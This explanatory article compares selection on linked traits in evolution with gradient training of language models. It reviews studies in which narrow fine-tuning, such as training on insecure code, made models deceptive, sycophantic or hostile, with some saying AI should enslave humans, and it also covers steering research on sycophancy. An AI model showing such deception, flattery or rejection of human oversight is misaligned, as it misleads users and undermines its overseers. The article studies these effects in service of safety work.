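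The two starting programs computed EQU partly by reusing the code for simpler operations. Deleting any instruction needed for OR also broke EQU, but some deletions broke EQU and left OR working, so the code for OR was a subset of the code for EQU. The same was true of AND in one of the programs.

The researchers rewarded one operation and either ignored or penalized the other, using 100 separate populations for each arrangement. The table shows how many populations lost the unrewarded operation.

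| Rewarded | Other operation | Lost when ignored | Lost when penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQU | OR | 3 | 100 |
| OR | EQU | 100 | 100 |
| EQU | AND | 1 | 47 |
| AND | EQU | 100 | 100 |

Rewarding OR made EQU disappear every time, because mutations could destroy the extra code that only EQU needed. Rewarding EQU almost always preserved OR, and programs performed OR more often. A penalty on OR still removed it in every population, so the traits could be separated in either direction, but only removing OR required selecting against it.

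AND was harder to remove. Only 47 populations lost it, though the penalty applied for thousands of generations. Many ways of breaking AND existed, but most also broke EQU or something else the program needed. Of the 46 successful changes the researchers analyzed, 27 involved two mutations at once, about 12 times as many as chance would produce. Either mutation alone probably brought no benefit.

Surprisingly, programs penalized for performing AND ended up performing EQU more often than unpenalized programs, averaging 343 times per lifetime compared with 261. In most cases, the mutation that removed AND would have been harmful without the penalty, so selection in the unpenalized populations tended to block a route to better programs. A loss of performance early in the separation of two traits therefore doesn't mean that performance will be worse once they are separated.

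### Modules

*Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) distinguishes *variation*, the differences that exist in a population now, from *variability*, the population's capacity to produce new ones. The matrix $G$ describes variation, but variability depends on how mutations affect traits, which is much harder to measure. In the butterflies, spots on the same wing differed in color before selection began, but those differences may have come from accidents of development that offspring don't inherit.

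Wagner and Altenberg call an organism *modular* when each gene mainly affects traits that work together and has few effects on traits with other jobs. In fruit flies, for example, researchers switched on a single gene in the wings, legs and antennae, and complete eyes grew there. The eye's position changed, but its parts stayed together.

Modularity helps organisms adapt because improving one part needn't spoil another that already works, but it can also restrict how a population divides its progress between traits. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) models two traits under selection of different strengths. When every mutation affected both traits, the more strongly selected trait improved exponentially faster, but when each mutation affected only one, both traits eventually improved at the same rate.

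Separate machinery also doesn't guarantee a low genetic correlation. In Darwin's finches, different molecular pathways regulate beak length and depth. Yet the genetic correlation between the two is about 0.2 in one species and 0.8 in another, perhaps because interbreeding between species introduces whole sets of genes together.

Where modules come from is less clear. Wagner and Altenberg think most arise when an integrated whole splits into parts. Selecting for change in one trait while keeping the others constant should favor mutations that weaken the connection between them. In their simulation, though, the connection took about 4,000 generations to weaken, much longer than the traits took to change. A breeder working for ten generations mostly has to use existing modules.

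Another proposal is that modules arise when goals vary separately. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated circuits to check whether two inputs differed, do the same for two other inputs, and combine the answers. With a fixed goal, the circuits solved the problem with tangled wiring. When the goal switched every 500 rounds between requiring both pairs to differ and requiring only one pair to differ, the circuits developed separate parts for the two comparisons and needed only a few changes to adapt to each switch. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a version simple enough to solve mathematically, which helps explain why changing goals can also speed up evolution.

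Modules can even arise when the goal never changes. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel input. Half the runs rewarded only correct answers, while the other half also penalized networks for having more or longer connections. After 25,000 generations, networks evolved with this penalty scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 for those evolved without it. More than half of the networks evolved with the penalty kept the left and right inputs in separate modules, and none of the others did.

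Clune and colleagues next changed the task so that a pattern on either side was enough. The networks evolved with a penalty on connections typically needed three generations to adapt, while the others needed 65. This adaptability was a by-product of the penalty, as nothing in the earlier selection had rewarded networks for being easy to change.

More varied training examples might likewise lead a language model to develop separate modules for agreement and certainty. But the simulated networks were tiny and learned by mutation, so the results don't show that language models have such modules, though they are a reason to look for them.

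### The same arithmetic in a language model

Language models don't breed, but a small training step follows the same arithmetic as one generation of selection. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how often a model shows behaviors A and B. The *gradient* $g_A$ lists how much $a$ would change if each weight in the network increased slightly, and $g_B$ does the same for $b$. To reduce A, training moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ against its gradient, so the change in weights is $-\eta g_A$. The resulting change in B is approximately

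$$\Delta b \approx -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The inner product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is large and positive when both behaviors depend on the same weights in the same way. It is zero when they depend on different weights, or when their shared effects cancel out. If it is negative, a step that reduces A will increase B.

Suppose both gradients have length 1. Their inner product is then the cosine of the angle between them, which we can set at 0.6. A step against A reduces A by $\eta$ and B by $0.6\eta$. To leave B alone, the developer removes the part of the step that points along $g_B$, which leaves $-\eta(g_A - 0.6\,g_B)$. The changes become

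$$\Delta a \approx -\eta(1 - 0.36) = -0.64\eta, \qquad \Delta b \approx -\eta(0.6 - 0.6) = 0$$

These numbers match the mouse breeder's because the inner products between gradients play the same role as $G$. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows more generally that natural selection and many learning algorithms fit one formula, $\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$. The force $f$ pushes toward improvement, the matrix $M$ reshapes that push, $b$ is bias (not the behavior rate above), and $\xi$ is noise.

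A developer can recover some of the lost progress more easily than a breeder can. Removing the shared part also shortens the step to 0.8 of its original length. Restoring it to full length raises progress on A from 0.64 to 0.8, as long as the step is still small enough for the approximation to hold.

Protecting more behaviors leaves less progress on A. If A's gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with each of two bystanders, and the bystanders' gradients are at right angles to each other, protecting both leaves $1 - 0.36 - 0.36 = 0.28$ of the progress before any stretching. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) protects a model's general abilities with this kind of correction, removing the part of each safety update that lies along directions important to those abilities. Researchers can also correct steering directions this way.

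Actual training works on particular answers to particular prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for how one training step on one example changes the model's answer to another prompt. The formula multiplies three factors: how the model converts internal scores into probabilities, the inner products between gradients, and how strongly the training example pushes those scores.

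How well the one-step arithmetic predicts the result of a whole training run depends on how much the gradients change during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the table of inner products between examples kept nearly the same pattern during fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between its initial and later versions. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites similar evidence that the relative influence of examples on one another stays roughly stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far a fine-tuned model can differ from its linear approximation.

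That is encouraging for short fine-tuning runs. However, a few large entries can dominate the similarity of a whole table, so the entry linking two particular behaviors could change a lot while the overall similarity barely changes. The weights can also move further from their starting values in long training runs.

The approximation also misses asymmetric effects, because inner products are symmetric. It implies that if a small step that increases EQU also increases OR, then a small step that increases OR must also increase EQU. But in the digital organisms, selection for OR destroyed EQU over thousands of generations. Such asymmetries only show up over many steps, so a developer has to train in both directions to find them.

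A correlation between two traits across different models is also weak evidence of the cosine between their gradients within any one model. Sycophancy and overconfidence might have a correlation of 0.6 across 20 models simply because some companies train more carefully than others.

### Where the analogy fails

Breeders depend on the variation their animals already have, plus occasional new mutations. In one long experiment, mice selected for body mass grew 70% heavier in about 35 generations and then stopped responding, probably because the experiment began with only 16 animals. Gradient training doesn't need a population of slightly different models, because it directly calculates how each weight should change. If the butterflies' problem had been a shortage of useful gene variants for color, a language model would have no exact equivalent.

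Preference training shares some of this limitation, since it usually can't reward an answer the model never gives. A developer can get around this by writing such answers and fine-tuning on them, which is much easier than waiting for a mutation.

Training can also pursue several goals together more precisely than breeding can. The mouse breeders had to rank each mouse on all the traits they wanted combined, then accept or reject the whole animal, including traits they never measured. A developer can calculate a separate gradient for each behavior and add training examples that demonstrate the behavior that should stay unchanged. The developer can also remeasure how much the gradients overlap after every training step and adjust the next step accordingly. These methods don't help with behaviors that nobody thought to measure.

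The largest difference between butterflies and language models may be how easily a model learns when to show a behavior. *Heteropsis* butterflies needed an evolutionary change in their wing tissue to make broad yellow rings only behind one vein. A language model can learn from examples to disagree with a user only when the user is wrong. Learning when each behavior is appropriate could separate two behaviors even if their gradients overlap heavily at first.

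A gene's effects can also depend on the environment. Pavličev and Cheverud describe a gene in stickleback fish that affects both armor and body growth in fresh water but only armor in the sea. Researchers who studied the fish only in the sea would have concluded that the gene had nothing to do with growth. Similarly, a developer who tests a model only on prompts like those in its training could wrongly conclude that two behaviors have been separated, when the model has learned to keep them apart only on such prompts.

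## If a model is taught one bad habit, which others follow?

One way to find linked behaviors is to train a model on a single bad habit and then measure the rest of its behavior. In early 2025, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means harmful, deceptive or hostile to people's interests.

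Later experiments used many other kinds of bad examples and more detailed tests. Most of the bad behaviors they measured tend to rise together, but by very different amounts, and sycophancy rises less than most.

### From insecure code to hostile answers

The discovery first appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and a fuller account followed in *Nature*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each training answer contained only code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. The trained model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

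The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. In some answers it said AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

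Three comparison models helped narrow down the cause. The first was trained on secure code. The second was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. The third was a "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests. None became broadly misaligned in the same way.

The second comparison is the most informative because the code was identical, so flawed code alone isn't enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers also matters. The third comparison shows that two kinds of bad behavior can change separately. The jailbroken model complied with harmful requests but didn't show the same hostility elsewhere, while the insecure-code models usually kept refusing such requests.

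Other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, have the same effect. Betley and colleagues also produced it with lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and trained another model on its answers, leaving out the instruction. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

The number-trained models gave misaligned answers most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Asking for answers as Python code also raised the rate in all the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. A test with ordinary questions can therefore miss the effect.

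Stopping training early doesn't look like a good way to prevent broader misalignment. In one open model, the versions trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their coding before about the 40th training step and in their broader behavior only afterward. But the model was still getting better at the coding task while the misalignment grew, so stopping early would have cut short the intended learning too.

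Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. One explanation is that the model contains a harmful persona, and another is that broad changes are easier to learn than narrow ones.

### How much of the effect comes from the measurement?

Most studies use the original scoring method, in which an AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Small changes to this method can greatly change the misalignment rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored identical sets of answers with different judges and rules, and the rate for one set ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. For a model trained on a legal dataset, the rate rose from 27% to 42% when an alignment score of exactly 30 also counted as misaligned.

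Studies also set different standards for coherence, which makes their rates hard to compare. The *Nature* paper raised the cutoff to 95 for some of its own models. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) discards only answers that score below 30, while *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) requires at least 70.

Harmless training data can also produce low rates of misalignment. Gupta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Training on harmless questions and answers involving excrement produced a rate of 4.5%. An earlier study had reported about 4% after training on insecure code, so a rate that low may reflect only that the training data was unusual.

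Researchers also disagree about which bad answers to count. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, trained a small model on ordinary datasets and read the answers the judge marked as misaligned. After training on fiction, the model responded to a question about diving with secondhand equipment by telling a rambling comic story. After training on customer support, it assured a user that putting a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet was safe. They attribute the first answer to the training topic carrying over into the answer and the second to a lack of knowledge, and argue that neither shows a general change of character.

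They then described the training data to the judge and told it to ignore such answers. The rates fell, leaving only traces of misalignment after the finance and fiction training. A co-author of the original study replied that this matters little for showing that the effect exists, since anyone can read the answers and find clear cases. It matters much more when comparing models, because one model may stray into its training topic more often.

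The length of training answers can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. Just 40 safe examples seemed to reverse most of the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice.

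But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. Answer length therefore explains much of the apparent recovery and later resistance, but not why the misalignment first appeared.

### Measuring eight behaviors separately

A single misalignment rate can't show which bad habits spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight bad habits separately, including sycophancy, hallucination and deception. It has 3,202 questions, about 400 for each behavior. In some of the sycophancy questions, the user insists on a wrong answer. The deception questions come from the MASK benchmark and pressure the model to deny a fact.

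The researchers took eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and trained each one separately on 13 datasets of bad examples, which covered subjects such as law, math and car repair. This produced 104 fine-tuned models, each made up of the original model plus an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The control for the insecure-code dataset was less closely matched, because it used secure code written for mostly different prompts.

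To deal with the spillover problem, the researchers removed test questions on the same subjects as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice couldn't raise its score by giving more of it. Two AI judges from different companies scored every answer, and the researchers averaged the results.

Some behaviors were already common before training and had less room to increase. The researchers therefore divided each increase by the room that remained. If $r$ is the rate of a behavior before training and $r'$ is the rate afterward, the shift is

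$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means the model now shows the behavior every time, and a negative number means an improvement. For example, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, gave deceptive answers to 40.7% of the deception questions before training. Training raised this rate by an average of 34.5 percentage points, out of a possible 59.3, so the shift was $0.345/0.593 \approx 0.58$.

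This adjustment makes increases look larger when a behavior was already common. For example, Gemma-4-31B's deception rate started at 70.3% and rose by only 12.3 points, about a third as much as Gemma-3-4B's, but its adjusted shift was still 0.425.

### Which habits followed?

The table shows the average results for each behavior. The percentage-point column averages the published increases for the eight models.

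| Behavior | Shift after bad examples | Increase after bad examples (percentage points) | Shift after good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | 21 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 19 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | 21 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human views, such as rejecting human oversight | 0.232 | 23 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | 21 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous instructions | 0.175 | 16 | −0.016 |
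| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 11 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | 5 | −0.021 |

All eight behaviors became more common on average, but sycophancy had the second-smallest increase, after help with weapons. Deception had the largest shift only because it started so high. In percentage points, it rose about as much as discrimination and abusive content, and slightly less than anti-human views.

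The controls suggest that the bad answers caused these increases. Models trained on good answers had an average shift of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for those trained on bad ones. The main exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, so training on code in general may explain part of its result for insecure code. The controls use the same prompts as the bad datasets, but their answers may differ in length, which could also have contributed to the difference.

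Training on good answers also reduced deception but did not change average sycophancy. This is modest evidence that such training can reduce one fault without affecting another, even when the examples target neither.

Two of the datasets taught faults that EMERGE also measures. Training on sycophantic answers shifted other behaviors by an average of 0.33, and training on hallucinated answers shifted them by 0.31. Both are well above the overall average, so teaching a model to be sycophantic can also worsen behaviors that have little to do with flattery.

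These results don't show whether sycophancy and hallucination increase each other, because both datasets covered so many subjects that the filter removed most of the relevant test questions. Only 28 hallucination questions remained for the sycophancy dataset, and 16 sycophancy questions for the hallucination dataset. The researchers required at least 100, so each average covers only the five behaviors that had enough. EMERGE also doesn't test overconfidence.

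### Is there one common factor?

A single score would be enough to describe the damage if all eight behaviors rose and fell together. The original eight questions measure the overall size of the damage fairly well. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the share of misaligned answers to those questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift on EMERGE.

The same score predicts which behaviors changed much less accurately, leaving 40.5% of the variance in the models' profiles unexplained. It accounts for 79% of the variance in anti-human views and 77% in hallucination, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. When Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with matching scores, 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

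A model can also score zero on the original questions and still have changed substantially. Models trained on one set of bad math answers scored zero, but their deception shifted by 0.31. Models trained on the insecure-code dataset also scored zero, but their discrimination shifted by 0.18. These models may be less susceptible than GPT-4o, or the plain questions may have missed misalignment that a request for Python would have revealed.

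Domingues and colleagues also estimated how many independent ways the behaviors varied. They first subtracted the average result for each dataset, which left only the differences between models trained on the same data. They then divided the remaining variation into *components*, each a fixed pattern of behaviors changing together. If component $i$ accounts for a fraction $p_i$ of the variance, the effective number of dimensions is

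$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$D$ equals 1 if a single pattern explains all the variance and 8 if eight separate patterns contribute equally. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, the second for 9.8% and the third for 4.1%. Together with the small remaining components, these give $D = 1.63$, compared with about 7.4 for randomly shuffled data.

In the first component, all eight behaviors increase together. The second is mostly deception, and the third is mostly help with weapons. These two behaviors also had the weakest correlations with the average shift, 0.65 for deception and 0.59 for help with weapons. The correlation was 0.74 for sycophancy and 0.92 for hallucination.

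A value of 1.63 suggests a strong common factor, but not necessarily a shared mechanism. After the researchers subtracted the dataset averages, the correlations depended on differences between models, which are weak evidence of links within any one model. Some models changed a lot on nearly every measure, while others hardly changed.

The table shows how large those differences were.

| Model | Average shift | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception |
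|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.320 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.116 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.173 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

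Qwen3.8-27B didn't become more sycophantic after training on sycophantic answers, or hallucinate more after training on hallucinated ones. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapters had little effect because they couldn't change some important parts of this model's unusual architecture. If so, the apparent lack of spread to other bad habits is weak evidence about whether the model's behaviors are linked.

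### Deception without sycophancy

Comparing two behaviors within the same model avoids this problem. In Gemma-3-4B, deception shifted by 0.583 and sycophancy by only 0.005. In percentage points, deception rose by 34.5 and sycophancy by 0.6.

The model started with a sycophancy rate of 48%, so a ceiling can't explain the difference. Training it on sycophantic answers also shifted its sycophancy by 0.263, although only 71 test questions remained for that comparison. So bad training can make a model much more deceptive while barely changing its average sycophancy.

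The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, with a single random seed, so chance in training could have affected this result. The 95% interval for Gemma-3-4B's sycophancy shift, −0.025 to 0.058, accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The average covers several datasets, so one unusual run would affect it less.

The training damaged the models in other ways. Gemma-3-4B lost almost six percentage points on tests of general ability, and its share of coherent answers fell by 17 points. A model that no longer knew the right answer could appear deceptive, but across all the fine-tuned models, changes in ability correlated only weakly with changes in deception (−0.16).

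Loss of coherence creates a different problem. EMERGE excludes incoherent answers, so it may compare different questions before and after training. When the researchers used only questions with scores from both stages, the pattern of results was almost identical. This check can't show how the model would have behaved on questions it no longer answered coherently.

A more serious concern is that the deception score may not measure deception. The judges compare each answer with a reference fact without checking what the model says under neutral conditions, so an honest mistake could count as a lie on questions that rely on the model's own knowledge. Gupta and colleagues also argue that benchmarks like MASK don't distinguish deception from following instructions, because the prompts often ask the model to play a role. That may help explain why even the untrained models had deception rates of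 40–70%.

The AI judges also disagreed with a human grader more often about deception than about most other behaviors. Their agreement with the grader was 0.44 and 0.36 for deception and 0.61 and 0.68 for sycophancy, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each figure comes from only about 22 answers and a single human grader.

The judges did worst on deception and help with weapons, the same two behaviors that fit the common factor least well. Random grading errors should mostly average out over thousands of answers. But if the judges consistently grade something other than deception, deception could look more separate from the other behaviors than it is.

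The sycophancy score combines three kinds of question that gave different results. Averaged over all models and datasets, the tendency to match a user's stated politics shifted by 0.248, and agreement with a user's wrong answer shifted by 0.125. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" shifted by only 0.005.

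## Is sycophancy one behavior or several?

The three kinds of sycophancy question in EMERGE gave such different results that sycophancy may be several behaviors. If so, a developer could fix one and leave the others unchanged, and an overall sycophancy score might not show that the others remain.

Researchers don't agree on what sycophancy covers. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors by whether the model favors the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. In 44 of the papers, models openly gave up a correct answer to match a user's mistake. Only one paper covered subtle deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly applying a lower standard.

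They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviors count. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference shown only through tone or by avoiding criticism averaged 0.21.

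The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on the SycEval benchmark, which presents a model with objections to its correct answers, but the least sycophantic model tested on ELEPHANT, which measures how much a model validates people who ask for advice.

### How steering works

Definitions alone can't settle whether two kinds of sycophancy depend on the same parts of a model, so researchers have looked inside. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A steering direction is usually the average activation when the model shows a behavior minus the average when it doesn't:

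$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this direction to its activations while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the behavior more common, and a negative one less common. Adding the direction doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends when the researchers stop adding it.

In a hypothetical model with two numbers in each activation, the average activation is (5, 2) when the model agrees with a false claim and (1, 2) when it corrects the claim. The agreement direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 0). The average activation is (4, 5) when the model praises the user and (1, 1) when it doesn't, so the praise direction is (3, 4).

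*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions line up. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is

$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 0 \times 4}{4 \times 5} = 0.6$$

Adding half of the agreement direction moves an activation from (2, 3) to (4, 3). The activation moves 2 units along the agreement direction and $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ units along the praise direction, so praise would probably increase too. If the praise direction were (0, 4), the cosine between the two directions would be zero and the activation wouldn't move along the praise direction.

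A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. A cosine near zero between the directions for two behaviors is therefore weak evidence that the behaviors are separate. Steering one behavior and measuring whether the other changes is more informative.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviors. *Sycophantic agreement* means repeating a user's false claim, *genuine agreement* means repeating a true one, and *sycophantic praise* means flattering the user. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that calls the user brilliant and answers 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

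The researchers used one dataset of simple arithmetic and eight of factual statements, such as which country a city is in. They varied whether the claim was true and whether the answer contained praise, so that neither predicted the other. To rule out ignorance, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when nobody suggested an answer.

They then compared the three directions in five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The early layers apparently represented agreement in general, while later ones distinguished agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one. From layer 30, the two directions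 moved somewhat closer again. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both in all layers, and the other models showed a similar pattern.

The team steered three of the models, one layer at a time. The table shows each behavior's average change across all layers, and the largest average change in either of the other two behaviors.

| Model | Steered behavior | Change in that behavior (percentage points) | Largest change in another (percentage points) |
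|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The apparently clear separation between the two kinds of agreement was a likely result of this test, because before steering the models already agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. Steering toward agreement could therefore only increase sycophantic agreement, and steering away from it could only reduce genuine agreement. A single direction that raised or lowered agreement with all claims would have produced much the same numbers.

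A harder test used questions about common misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport, and left room for both kinds of agreement to increase. Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering toward sycophantic agreement raised that behavior by 2.9 points and genuine agreement by only 0.1. Steering toward genuine agreement raised that behavior by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The behaviors still moved separately, but the effects were small.

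The results were mixed in longer conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

The evidence on praise doesn't have the same ceiling problem, but it comes from an artificial task. Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and classified the adjective it produced. Compliments in ordinary answers might respond differently.

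### Facts and opinions

Two kinds of sycophancy can share a direction in one model but not in another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and a scripted reply corrected the claim or stayed neutral. The user then pushed back, and the researchers recorded whether the model gave in.

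They also trained simple detectors to recognize sycophancy from the activations. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic conversation above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the factual and opinion directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual detector tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
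| Factual detector tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion detector tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion detector tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma seems to represent opinion and factual sycophancy in nearly the same way, and steering along either direction worked about equally well on both. Llama represents them more separately. Its rate of opinion sycophancy varied by 59 percentage points with steering along the opinion direction and by 19 with steering along the factual one. For factual sycophancy, the figures were 22 and 11.

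Even in Llama, where the directions were almost perpendicular, steering one kind of sycophancy substantially affected the other. This may be because later layers can combine information from perpendicular directions. Adjusting the two directions separately still reduced sycophancy more than adjusting a single combined direction. The lowest sycophancy rates the researchers could reach without too many unusable answers were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions with the combined direction, and 9% and 7% with separate ones.

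### Shared and separate attention heads

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that produce sycophancy, especially *attention heads*, which move information between words. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, started with questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the conversation without the suggestion, and measured how much this restored the correct answer.

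In Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the ten early heads with the largest effects were the same whether the user gave the wrong answer's letter or described the answer. Eight also matched when the user suggested the wrong answer only after the model had answered, but only four matched when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads that mattered only for this kind of pushback carried the original correct answer, apparently suppressing it. This could help explain why bad training affected the "Are you sure?" questions in EMERGE so differently from the others.

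Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found much more overlap. They told Gemma-2-9B to adopt one of three personas: one that agrees out of warmth, one that flatters to win approval and one that gives in to avoid conflict. Across 948 social situations, an AI judge often couldn't identify the persona from the answers, but a simple classifier identified it every time from the model's activations, from layer 14 onward.

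But the three personas depended on largely the same attention heads. Of the 96 tested, 26 mattered more for the warm persona than for the other two, and none were specific to either of those. Even disabling the warm persona's most important heads together removed less than 5% of its layer's effect.

The perfect classification is weaker evidence of separate behaviors than it sounds, because the personas came from different written instructions and the classifier could have relied on the wording. Accuracy was still 96.7% when the researchers removed the personas and varied only the situation, but the situations also differed in wording. The researchers also did not test whether steering could turn one persona's behavior into another's.

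### Reading a behavior isn't controlling it

Some apparent activation directions disappear under closer testing. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged their answers. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about 42–43% of the time. The researchers looked in the activations just before the second answer for a direction that would predict which answers the model would abandon.

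In a pilot with Qwen, a direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to find it, but only 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, below the 0.70 set in advance as the minimum for a useful direction. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back, so it could find a strong direction when one existed.

This is compatible with the findings of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who used larger models and took activations from the end of the answer, after the model had already agreed. It is harder to predict from earlier activations whether a model will give in. Aamir and Bin Adil also note that a direction could exist in larger models or in individual attention heads.

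The two models tested, Qwen and Llama, were also more susceptible to different kinds of pressure. "Are you sure?" made Qwen switch to a wrong answer 50% of the time, and an emotional appeal did so 38% of the time. For Llama, the rates were 38% and 52%. A developer therefore can't assume that what works best on one model will work best on another.

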